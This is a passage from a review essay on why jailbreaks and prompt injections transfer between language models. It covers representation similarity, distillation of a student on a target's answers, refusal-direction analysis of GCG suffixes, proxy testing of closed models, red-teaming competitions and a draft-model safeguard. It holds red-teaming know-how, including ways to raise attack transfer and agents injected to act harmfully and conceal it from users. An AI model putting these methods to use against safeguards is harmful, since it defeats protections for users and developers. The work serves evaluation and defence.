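In 57 of the 190 pairs, both models come from the same developer. These pairs tended to be more similar, but their models also have much else in common, which also complicates the result. Angell described the overall correlation as loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The correlation would be more informative if it also held for just the 133 pairs of models from different developers.

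A listener at the talk objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would respond very differently to harmful ones. Angell answered that harmless prompts are a weaker basis for prediction, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. That answers the suspicion that the measure merely detects similar refusals, but the listener's example still shows that high similarity can't guarantee transfer. Wolf and colleagues' consistency training also suggests this, since it brought representations closer without restoring refusal.

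Results for image classifiers are also mixed. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared CKA scores with transfer among many convolutional networks. A simple model predicted transfer with over 90% accuracy for some kinds of attack, but not all. More complex networks had lower similarity scores and were more vulnerable to transferred attacks, so attacks can transfer to a weak target even when it differs from the source.

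Transfer also depends on the kind of jailbreak. The ICLR 2026 version of Angell and colleagues' *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than cipher jailbreaks. It explains that natural language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit peculiarities of single models. The tokenizer explanation predicts the same difference, because tokenizers split enciphered text into many short pieces, and different tokenizers may split it differently. Differences in ability could also produce it. Angell mentioned that a model may misunderstand a disguised request rather than refuse it, and then its answer isn't harmful.

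### Making one model more like another

A correlation can't show that similarity causes transfer, so Angell and colleagues tried to change similarity deliberately. They trained a student model to imitate a teacher from another family and then treated the teacher as the target. There were three pairs:

| Teacher (target) | Student (source) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
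| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B |

Each student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, so the training data also included 5,120 refusals the student had generated in response to harmful requests. The teacher received no harmful requests during this process.

Similarity between Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 14B rose from 0.28 to 0.42. By the formula above, they went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. These gains may be larger than they would be on unfamiliar text, because the instructions used for training and for measuring similarity both came from the Alpaca dataset.

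Transfer rose for all three pairs. In one measurement, Angell and colleagues took the 10,329 existing inputs, selected those whose strength on the student passed a threshold, and averaged their success on the teacher. This average increased during training at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

This increase came only from a change in which attacks were selected. The attacks and the teacher stayed the same, so no attack became more effective against the teacher. Suppose four attacks are strong on the student and have success scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 on the teacher, an average of 0.45. If training makes the student resist the last two, they drop out of the selection, the average rises to 0.8, and the student becomes a better predictor of the teacher's weaknesses.

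In one example from Angell, a well-known role-play jailbreak had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. After the Qwen model was trained to imitate Llama's harmless answers, it largely resisted the jailbreak too. Angell chose this single jailbreak because it separated the models most clearly, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

In the other measurement, Angell and colleagues used GCG to find new suffixes on each student before and after the imitation training, then tried them on the teacher. Suffixes from the trained student transferred better for every pair and at every strength threshold. Angell reports that the improvement was marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% for the next and higher for the largest. Because these attacks were new, their success is better evidence that similarity can help an attacker than the change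 in selection is.

### What the intervention can and can't separate

Distillation didn't change either model's tokenizer. The student received the teacher's answers as text and split them with its own tokenizer, so the two models' tokenizations of each suffix differed as much after training as before. A change in tokenizer mismatch therefore can't explain the increase in transfer. The mismatch may still have reduced transfer both before and after distillation, but the experiment can't measure by how much because it kept the mismatch constant.

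Shared data and shared representations are much harder to tell apart here. Training the student on 52,000 answers written by the teacher also made their representations more similar, and both explanations predict better transfer. Similarity jumped early and levelled off well before the end of training, while Angell and colleagues report that transfer increased throughout. They suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. It could also mean that the student was learning something else that helps transfer, such as the teacher's style of answering.

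Fine-tuning itself could affect the student, regardless of who wrote the answers. The training data included refusals, which amount to a little safety training. When Angell and colleagues left out the refusals, the student's safeguards collapsed. A listener asked whether the student's new resistance to the role-play jailbreak came from the teacher or was a side effect of further training, and Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell.

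Two control students, both trained on the same instructions, would help. One could train on its own harmless answers and refusals, which would show what further training does without a teacher. The other could train on the answers of an unrelated third model. If suffixes from that student transferred to the original teacher just as well, the gain would not depend on resembling that teacher.

The wording of the paper's conclusion has become more cautious. The 2025 version says that the added similarity causally improves transfer. The abstract under the new title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, says that increasing similarity systematically increases transfer. The weaker claim fits the experiment better, although "emerges from" in the title still suggests a cause.

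### A teacher's weakness in harmless answers

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a student can inherit weakened refusals from answers that contain nothing harmful. They weakened the refusals of a Llama 2 and a Qwen 2.5 teacher by shifting their activations against the refusal direction, then trained a student on the teachers' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. As a control, which the earlier experiment lacked, they trained another student on the normal teacher's answers to the same prompts.

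Every student started from the same model as its teacher. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests each model answered harmfully. In each family, the teacher's refusals get weaker with each row.

| Condition | Llama 2 teacher | Llama 2 student | Qwen 2.5 teacher | Qwen 2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal teacher | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Weakened slightly | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| Weakened more | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
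| Weakened strongly | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| Weakened most | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

Konig and colleagues summarize each row as the rise in the student's rate divided by the rise in the teacher's. For the bottom row this gives

The ratio is (33 − 2) / (97 − 1) ≈ 0.32 for Llama 2 and (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) ≈ 0.61 for Qwen 2.5.

The Llama 2 students stayed almost as safe as the control until the teacher had lost nearly all of its refusals, while the Qwen students became steadily less safe. The bottom Llama row is less reliable than the others because 19% of that teacher's outputs were degenerate.

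A teacher's harmless answers can evidently carry information about how readily it refuses. This supports a role for shared data after pretraining, but in a narrow setting. Konig and colleagues did not test students from another family, and they cite earlier work suggesting that the effect may fail when teacher and student have different base models. Angell and colleagues' three imitation pairs all crossed families, so the same process may not explain their results. Konig and colleagues also tested direct requests rather than attacks. A student that refuses less would be easier to break with suffixes from almost any source, which would look like better transfer even if it shared no particular flaw with the teacher.

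Shifting the teacher's activations in a random direction would show whether the loss of refusals is specific to the refusal direction. Konig and colleagues list this as future work.

### How a suffix moves a model away from refusal

Neighbour similarity compares whole models, so it can't show why one suffix transfers and another doesn't. Ball and colleagues studied individual suffixes. They ran GCG on four models: Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-7B from 2023, and Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-3B from 2024. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests, or 10,000 per model. They then tested how well each suffix worked on requests other than the one it was made for.

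Let r be the refusal direction, a the model's activation vector at the end of the request, and a′ the vector after the suffix has been added. Three quantities describe the situation:

refusal connectivity = a · r,

suffix push = a · r − a′ · r,

orthogonal shift = the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to r.

For a two-dimensional example, let r = (1, 0), a = (4, 1) and a′ = (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 4, so the request activates refusal strongly. The suffix reduces the component along r from 4 to 1, so the push is 3. It also increases the perpendicular component from 1 to 5, so the orthogonal shift is 4.

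Ball and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how these quantities relate to success. Each coefficient in the table gives the change in the log-odds of success when one quantity increases by one standard deviation and the other two stay at their averages. Coefficients marked n.s. are not statistically significant. The last two columns are for suffixes found on one model and tried on another.

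| | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 | Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 | Qwen 2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (n.s.) | −1.26 | −1.64 (n.s.) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 | 1.34 | −0.99 (n.s.) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.59 (n.s.) |
| Variance explained | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% | 35% | 4% |

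A coefficient of 3.05 means that increasing push by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, this raises the probability of success from 2.9% to 38.7%. On Llama 3.2, the same increase raises it only from 0.14% to 0.41%. Push matters there too, but the model is so resistant to begin with that most suffixes still fail.

The signs of the first two rows have a simple interpretation. What remains of the refusal component after the suffix is

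a′ · r = refusal connectivity − suffix push.

If this remainder determines whether the model refuses, attacks should be less likely to succeed as connectivity increases and more likely to succeed as push increases. Every significant coefficient in those two rows has the expected sign. A larger orthogonal shift, however, is associated with more success on Qwen and Llama 3.2 but less on Vicuna and Llama 2.

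A suffix made for one request was only slightly more likely to work on another with a similar meaning, and this similarity accounted for at most 4.8% of the variance.

Ball and colleagues also tried to increase transfer between requests by rewarding these shifts during the search. On Llama 3.2, rewarding push raised the success rate from 1.38% to 2.14%, and rewarding orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%. These are the best of six settings, and the gain for orthogonal shift is 24 more successes in 2,000 trials. Rewarding either shift too strongly made the suffixes worse. Rephrasing requests so that they activate refusal less had a very small effect, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2.

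Measuring suffix push comes close to measuring success itself. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that removing the refusal component stops a model from refusing, so a suffix that removes it should succeed. It is still unclear why a string fitted to one model should also push a different model away from refusal. The data to answer this may already exist. One could measure each suffix's push on both Llama 3.2 and Qwen and check whether the two values rise together. If they do, the models respond similarly to the suffixes, even though each has its own refusal direction.

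### Why Llama's suffixes work on Qwen but not the reverse

Suffixes found on Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen far more often than Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama 3.2. The regression for suffixes transferred from Llama to Qwen showed a pattern similar to that for Qwen's own suffixes. In the regression for transfer from Qwen to Llama, no coefficient was significant. Ball and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of successes, which left almost no variation to explain. The result is not evidence that push is irrelevant on Llama.

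Mutual nearest-neighbour similarity can't explain this imbalance, because it has the same value in both directions. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions before they looked for a relationship, so their analysis could not have detected that attacks transferred much better in one direction than in the other.

Tokenizers are also an unlikely explanation. Nurlanov and colleagues found that Llama 3 and Qwen split the study's multi-model suffixes into the same tokens. If the same holds for these suffixes and model versions, a suffix optimized on Qwen would usually reach Llama 3.2 as the same tokens and still fail.

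The simplest explanation is that Llama 3.2 is harder to break than Qwen. In the search experiment on Llama 3.2, ordinary GCG suffixes succeeded in only about 1.4% of trials even though they were found on that model, so suffixes found elsewhere were unlikely to do well. Ball and colleagues describe Llama 3.2 as the more aligned model, and Qwen was the easiest of the four models to break with its own suffixes. In the earlier formula for matching tokens, the vulnerability v is high for Qwen and low for Llama 3.2.

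Suffixes that overcome strong safety training might also be more effective in general, which would give Llama a high source strength s. Two models are too few to separate this effect from Qwen's vulnerability. Testing both models' suffixes on a third model would help, because the target's vulnerability would be the same for both sets. If Llama's suffixes still did better, the difference would come from the suffixes.

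### How much shared training data explains

The shared-data explanation began with Zou and colleagues, who suggested that attacks developed on Vicuna worked well against GPT-3.5 because Vicuna had learned from ChatGPT. Their results only partly support this. Over four attempts, GPT-3.5 was the easiest of the closed models to break, but the better of the two suffixes developed on Vicuna alone worked no more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4.

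In the later RAILS experiments, attacks found on Vicuna transferred to GPT-3.5 less often than attacks found on Qwen or Llama 2, two models with no such known link to ChatGPT. Vicuna's attacks also transferred poorly to other targets, so a fairer test is whether they did relatively better on GPT-3.5. Compared with Llama 2, Vicuna had seven fewer successes on GPT-3.5, eleven fewer on Gemini Pro and two fewer on GPT-4 Turbo. The gap was smaller on GPT-3.5 than on Gemini Pro, which suggests that imitation helped, but it was smaller still on GPT-4 Turbo, which suggests the opposite. Both differences may be noise, since the experiment used 41 requests and one set of searches.

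Results from other imitation models are no more conclusive. DistilLlama2-7B shared a base model with its teacher, Llama2-7B-Chat, but was still easy to break with suffixes, so shared pretraining and imitation together did not pass on resistance to attack. Suffixes developed on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also failed to lengthen R1's output.

In contrast to these cases, the three distillations by Angell and colleagues are the best evidence that training on a target's answers helps attacks transfer to it. Their experiment compares the same student before and after distillation, while a comparison between Vicuna and Qwen mixes the effect of imitation with every other difference between the two models. It seems that imitation can improve a particular source but doesn't make every student a good source of attacks on its teacher.

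All of this concerns data added after pretraining. The pretraining data is far larger and might matter more. One result hints that it does. When Angell and colleagues distilled an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the similarity between the two models hardly changed. They explain that small models in a family are often already distilled from larger ones or trained on the same data. If so, shared data had produced most of the similarity before the experiment, and it could be the cause of both similarity and transfer in the observed pairs.

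In the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues, shared data led attacks to transfer only when patterns in the data forced the features into similar arrangements. Text is full of such patterns, and different collections of web text have many of them in common. Two language models could therefore develop similar weaknesses without being trained on the same documents.

To test this, researchers could pretrain several small models with the same architecture and tokenizer. Some would be trained on the same corpus, and others on separate corpora of either the same kind or different kinds, such as news and computer code. All would then receive identical safety training. If attacks transferred as well between models trained on separate corpora of the same kind as between models trained on the same corpus, the particular documents would not matter. If transfer between models trained on different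 kinds of text also tracked the measured similarity of their representations, that would be evidence that representations are the immediate cause.

### Why text can transfer when vectors can't

Gupta and colleagues found that their attacks on representations almost never transferred between independent models, which may seem to conflict with these findings. If similar representations make jailbreaks transfer, attacks made directly on those representations might be expected to transfer best.

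The conflict disappears once *similar* is defined precisely. Neighbour similarity doesn't depend on coordinates. In Gupta and colleagues' idealized pair of networks, one network's representation is a rotated copy of the other's, so every prompt has the same neighbours in both and the similarity is 1. Attacks on the input transfer between these two networks, but vectors added to the representation usually don't.

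The same theory can also explain pairs with low similarity and strong transfer. Suppose model A places three prompts at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first prompt's nearest neighbour is the second. Model B triples the first coordinate, which moves the second prompt to (3, 0) and makes the third prompt the nearest neighbour instead. If B's readout divides the first coordinate by three and otherwise matches A's, both models compute the same output for every input. Any attack on the text then transfers perfectly, so transfer does not require the models to have similar neighbours.

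It isn't sufficient in theory either, since two models can agree on harmless prompts and still respond differently to a strange suffix. No highly similar pair among these 20 models showed weak transfer, but many of the models share a developer. The pattern may not hold for a pair whose safety training differs as much as in the listener's example.

Most pairs of models from different families share the input string but not a tokenizer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a 2026 restatement of Gupta and colleagues' argument, is therefore wrong about these pairs when it says that text enters models through a shared, discrete tokenizer. The argument doesn't need a common tokenizer, though, because each model's tokenizer and embedding table can be part of the private processing that turns the string into that model's own coordinates. The distillation results fit this reading,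 because transfer improved while the tokenizers remained different.

Experiments on image classifiers show that an attack targeting a representation can still transfer if it is delivered through the input. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) altered pictures so that a source network represented each one like a different, chosen picture, then tested whether other networks did the same. They did to a high degree when the source network had been slightly trained against attacks. The other networks received only the pixels and computed the similar representation from them. This resembles a suffix that pushes both Llama 3.2 and Qwen away from refusal along directions that have no coordinates in common.

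The two lines of work together make a prediction that a single experiment could test by training a student on the harmless answers of a teacher from a different family but with the same width. Neighbour similarity should rise, and text suffixes should transfer better. Soft prompts should still fail to transfer unless the training also happens to align the two models' coordinates, which imitating text does not require.

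## Testing closed models through open proxy models

When a red team tests a closed model with attacks developed on an open proxy, the conclusions it can draw depend heavily on whether any of the attacks succeed.

### What a success or a failure shows

A single genuine success proves that the closed model has a weakness, whichever model the attack was developed on. But closed models also answer some harmful requests without an attack, so some apparent successes aren't caused by the attack. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports how well images optimized on a small Qwen model worked on two closed models from 2025. With the paper's own attack, GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 26% of requests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 20%. Without an attack, the rates were 24% and 30%. All the rates are multiples of 2%, so the test may have used only 50 requests,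 in which case the gain on GPT-5 was a single request.

A failure shows much less. Suppose that n independent attacks all fail. The 95% upper bound on the true success rate p is the rate at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 100 attacks the bound is 2.95%, which is not especially reassuring. If the true success rate were 1%, all 100 attacks would still fail 37% of the time, and an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

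The bound also covers only attacks from the same kind of search on the same proxy. Meade and colleagues tried nine transferred suffixes on Llama2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, with 25 requests each, and got no harmful answers. If the 225 trials were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 1.3%. But trials with the same suffix tend to succeed or fail together. If each suffix works on either every request or none, there were effectively only nine trials, and the bound is 28%. Neither bound applies to attacks found by searching on Llama 2 itself. Nurlanov and colleagues later reached a 90.2% success rate with such a search, though they used a different attack, request set and judge.

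A cleaner comparison of reused and newly searched suffixes came from correcting a mistake. In an Alignment Forum post, *Jailbreak steering generalization*, Ball and Panickssery (2024) found that adversarial suffixes succeeded only about 3% of the time on Vicuna-13B. A reader asked why the rate was so low when Zou and colleagues had reported more than 95%. Panickssery replied that they had reused existing suffixes without searching again for each model and request, "relying too much on the 'transferable' claim". They then ran the searches, and Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) report both sets of results in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, for the same 352 requests and judges.

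| Model | Reused suffix | New suffix for each model and request |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 3.13% | 85.51% |
| Vicuna 7B | 36.93% | 86.36% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 23.86% | 58.81% |
| MPT 7B | 50.00% | 12.78% |

The new suffixes were specific to each request as well as each model, so the difference doesn't measure the loss from changing models alone. On MPT, the reused suffix did better than the new ones. A direct search can therefore miss a weakness that a reused suffix finds, so a careful red team would try both.

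### What a closed deployment adds

An open proxy is usually just a model, while the closed target is a system built around one. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that it is called a model card rather than a system card because other people will build and maintain the systems that use these open-weight models.

A closed service may check the prompt with one classifier and the answer with another. An attack then has to get through three stages:

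P(success) = P(prompt passes) × P(model complies, if the prompt passed) × P(answer passes, if the model complied).

Suppose the first classifier lets 10% of the attacks through, the model complies with 40% of those, and the second classifier misses 20% of the harmful answers. The overall success rate is 0.8%, so there is about a 45% chance that 100 attacks would all fail. If they did, the red team would see only refusals, even though the model would comply 40% of the time for an attacker who found a way around the classifiers.

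The system prompt, which is text the developer places before the user's message, is another unknown. It may contain instructions to refuse more or less often, and it puts the attack in a different context from the one the search optimized it for. The tokenizer may be unknown too. *The African Language Tax* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google haven't released the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini. Their services report how many tokens a text contains but not where each token begins and ends.

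Developers can also change the model or its filters without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in June, the cause may be a patch, a new filter or a different model. Meade and colleagues cited such changes, along with the unknown filters and system prompts, as reasons for not discussing their results on closed models at length.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) shows how quickly such results become outdated. Its main tests date from May 2026. After disclosing their attack to developers, the researchers repeated part of the evaluation on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Four older attacks failed on all 50 AdvBench requests, which would put the upper bound on each one's success rate at about 6%. Those failures were poor evidence about the paper's new attack, one version of which still succeeded on 38% of the same requests according to one judge and 36% according to another. The judges disagreed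 widely on a second version, putting its success rate at 8% and 50%.

The choice of attack can also change which closed model looks safer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) compares several attacks on GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025). In single attempts, GCG suffixes succeeded on 12.67% of requests to GPT-4o and 1.33% of requests to Claude. The Adaptive attack reversed the order, succeeding on 4.53% of requests to GPT-4o and 11.93% of requests to Claude. Repeated attempts raised the success rate on Claude to 44% for Adaptive but only 2% for GCG.

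### Open relatives of closed models

The natural choice of proxy is an open model from the same developer. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) states that Gemma 4 uses the same tokenizer as the Gemini models of 2025, with a vocabulary of 262,000 entries. A red team can therefore probably see how Gemini splits a text by running Gemma's tokenizer, though a later Gemini may use a different one. The team can check for a match by comparing Gemma's token counts with those Google's service reports. A different count on even one string would rule out an exact match, and agreement on thousands of unusual strings would make one very likely.

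OpenAI's closed models also have an open relative, gpt-oss. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) lists GPT-5's tokenizer as o200k_base, which OpenAI has published. According to *LLMs4All* (2025), gpt-oss uses an extended version, o200k_harmony, and was trained using methods from o3 and other OpenAI models. If the additions are mainly markers for the chat format, the two tokenizers should split ordinary text identically. Claude appears to have no comparable open relative.

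It is less clear that these relationships help attacks transfer. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 attacks, all readable conversations, that had worked fully on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them unchanged on five closed models. A judge scored each response from 0 to 5 for harm.

| Closed model | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 of 40 (90.0%) | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 7 |
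| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 of 40 (70.0%) | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 40 (15.0%) | 2 |

GPT-5 shares a developer and most of a tokenizer with the source model, gpt-oss-120b, yet it was no easier to break than Gemini. Attacks could still transfer better within a model family. With 40 attacks, the difference between two rates near 70% is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and GPT-5 may have stronger safety training that cancels the benefit. The attacks are also in ordinary prose, where a shared tokenizer should make little difference according to the tokenizer explanation. gpt-oss-120b was also the judge, so its errors may have influenced both which 40 attacks were chosen and how they were scored.

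*JailBound* offers a rough comparison, because its attacks came from Qwen2.5-14B, which is unrelated to any of the closed targets. They succeeded on 47.5% of requests to Gemini 3 Pro, 32.9% to GPT-5.1 and 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.5. Relative to Gemini, OpenAI's model was about 15 points more vulnerable to attacks from gpt-oss than to attacks from Qwen. Attacks transferring better within a model family would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the attacks, judges and model versions all differ.

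*ContextualJailbreak* gives clearer evidence of a family effect by replaying attacks among open models (two sizes of gpt-oss, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 70B).

| Attacks found on | On Qwen 8B | On gpt-oss 20B | On Llama 70B | On gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

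Comparing differences, as with matching tokenizers, isolates the benefit of a shared family. With gpt-oss 120B and Llama as sources, and gpt-oss 20B and Qwen as targets, the family benefit is

(72 − 70) − (8 − 92) = 86 points.

Three other comparisons of this kind in the table give 74, 28 and 16 points. All four results are positive, but they vary too much for a reliable estimate. The two gpt-oss models also share much more than a tokenizer, so the benefit may not extend to a closed model that shares only a developer with them.

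For models that also read images, *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) reports that pairing each closed target with a related open proxy worked better than pairing them at random. "Related" is meant loosely here, since the proxy for GPT-4o was MiniGPT-4, which OpenAI didn't make.

*JailBound* also reports that prompts the search had pushed furthest towards success on Qwen transferred less well than prompts from settings where small changes had a large effect on safety. On GPT-5.1, the rates were 25.5% and 40.3% respectively. The best attack on a proxy may be fitted too closely to it to transfer well, as Zou and colleagues saw in the later steps of their search.

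### How far open models trail

A proxy might also fail because it is weaker than the target. Google DeepMind's Gemma report includes scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. On June 19, 2026, the top closed model, Claude Fable 5, had 1508 points and the best open one, GLM 5.1, had 1475 and ranked fifteenth. Under the usual formula for such ratings, the chance that people prefer the closed model's answer is

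1 / (1 + 10^(−33/400)) ≈ 55%.

For Gemma 4 31B, which has 1451 points, the figure is 58%. So the gap in everyday answers is small, though it may be larger on hard tasks, which such votes don't measure well.

For red teams, the gap in resistance to attack probably matters more. The image-attack study attributes its poor results to the size difference between its 7-billion-parameter source and the closed targets. In *ContextualJailbreak*, however, attacks from gpt-oss 20B worked better on gpt-oss 120B than attacks from the much larger Llama model did, so size alone doesn't make a model a good proxy.

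### Attacks replayed after public competitions

The largest body of transfer results on closed models comes from public red-teaming competitions, where people attack many models in the same scenarios and the organizers then replay the successful attacks on other models. Most of the attacks are prompt injections, so the results may not fully apply to jailbreaks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming competition that the company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and more than 60,000 succeeded. When the organizers replayed attacks across models, those that had broken robust models also tended to work on weaker ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses.

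*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, in which about 272,000 attempts on 13 models produced 8,648 successes. To succeed, an attack had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, hide this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers chose 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others.

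Attack success depended heavily on the direction of transfer. The 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks from Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Qwen attacks succeeded 25–64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

A red team that used this Qwen model as its only proxy would have found nothing wrong with Opus 4.5, but people attacking Opus directly broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. This illustrates the asymmetry better than the Llama 2 case because both models were tested on the same scenarios under the same judging rules.

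Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit more basic flaws in how models follow instructions. Selection may also contribute, because participants could switch between models and reuse attacks that had worked. An attack credited to Opus may therefore already have been refined on several other models. The pattern may not extend to GCG suffixes, for which Meade and colleagues saw no such advantage.

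The organizers also replayed attacks on the models they came from, and many failed the second time, though at least half still worked on the Claude and GPT models. These failures affect how to interpret transfer rates. If an attack works on its source model only half of the time, a 25% success rate on another model means it kept half of its effect.

Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model in the study. These attacks can't be used to calculate an upper bound on the transfer rate, because the organizers selected them for that failure. The release is useful for testing open agents and gives attackers little to use against those closed models.

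Some attacks transferred widely. A group of 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Readable attacks can evidently work across several tokenizers. A few such templates may be more useful to a red team than thousands of attacks fitted to one proxy.

### Attacks aimed at the target

Automated attackers can adapt to the target too. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write prompt injections. It was trained against one frontier model and also had a high success rate on another, GPT-6 Luna. The paper suggests training the attacker further against any new target on which it rarely succeeds. A low transfer rate therefore doesn't show that the target would resist an adapted attacker.

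The same problem affects comparisons in developers' own reports. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker, in 85 recorded agent tasks. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing models. A low attack success rate on Beam could mean that Beam is robust, or that Shade learned attacks suited to Claude. Replaying a recorded task on a different model can also make that model behave in unexpected ways.

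Testing a closed model directly can also miss jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, defined as those that succeed on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. It found many on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. On the first two models, a search guided by experts found about ten times as many as a random search, so a skilled attacker with a better method might break the other two. The definition also excludes a jailbreak whose highest success rate in any area is 70%.

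### Using transfer as a defence

If an attack on a large model also works on a small one, a defender can use the small model to detect the attack with little compute. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. A draft model with about 130 million parameters first writes 20 answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, then checks each answer together with the prompt. If it flags more than 15% of the answers (at least four) as unsafe, the system refuses and never sends the prompt to the large model.

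This can work even when the attack transfers unreliably. If each draft answer were independently unsafe 40% of the time, the system would catch the prompt 98% of the time. If the rate were 20%, it would catch the prompt 59% of the time. For a harmless prompt with a 1% rate of unsafe drafts, the chance of a false alarm would be about 0.004%. Real drafts of the same prompt are not fully independent, so the true figures will be less favourable.

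Cai and colleagues tested attacks made for three large models from 2024. The better draft model reduced missed attacks by an average of 32.4% compared with Llama Guard reading only the prompt. This averages a 57% reduction for GCG and a reduction of only 7.74% for AutoDAN, whose attacks are readable. The average reduction was 17.38% compared with Llama Guard reading the large model's finished answer, but it varied so much that the system was probably worse in some settings.

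Detection was much faster in every case, taking 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the large model's full answer could take almost nine seconds with Phi-3 and more than five and a half minutes with Qwen 1.5. Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98%, the same as for Llama Guard alone. However, those prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and knowledge tasks, and false alarms may be more common for legitimate questions about medicine or computer security.

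Some of the benefit may not come from transfer. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, has no safety training, so it may write unsafe answers to harmful requests even without the jailbreak. Testing the same requests without the jailbreak would show how much it adds.

An attacker who knows about the system would look for prompts that break the large model but not the draft model. Cai and colleagues argue that the models' different tokenizers and vocabularies make this difficult, but the evidence on suffixes suggests otherwise. Gubri and colleagues found suffixes that worked almost perfectly on one model and hardly ever on others, even though they were not trying to evade a draft model. RAILS can also score a string under several tokenizers in one search. As with a proxy test, the absence of an alarm does not show that a prompt is safe.

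### When to use a proxy and when to seek direct access

An automated search may score hundreds of thousands of candidate strings. Running it on an open proxy is faster and cheaper than running it on a commercial service, where the developer might block the account. Researchers can also save an open model's exact weights and repeat a test years later, and they can examine its gradients, attention and refusal direction to find out why an attack works. A red team can improve its proxy by training it on the target's harmless answers, as Angell and colleagues did with open models.

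The best proxy is probably the open model that is hardest to break, plus a second from the target's own family if one exists. Using several unrelated proxies also makes the results depend less on the quirks of any one model. However many proxies are used, attacks that fail on the target don't prove it is safe.

Evaluators need the developer's cooperation to answer some questions. With the classifiers switched off, they could measure how often the model itself refuses, then switch the classifiers on one at a time to see what each contributes. A fixed model version would let them repeat the test. Access to output probabilities would allow far stronger searches for attacks, and knowing the tokenizer would let evaluators check whether an attack was split into the intended tokens.

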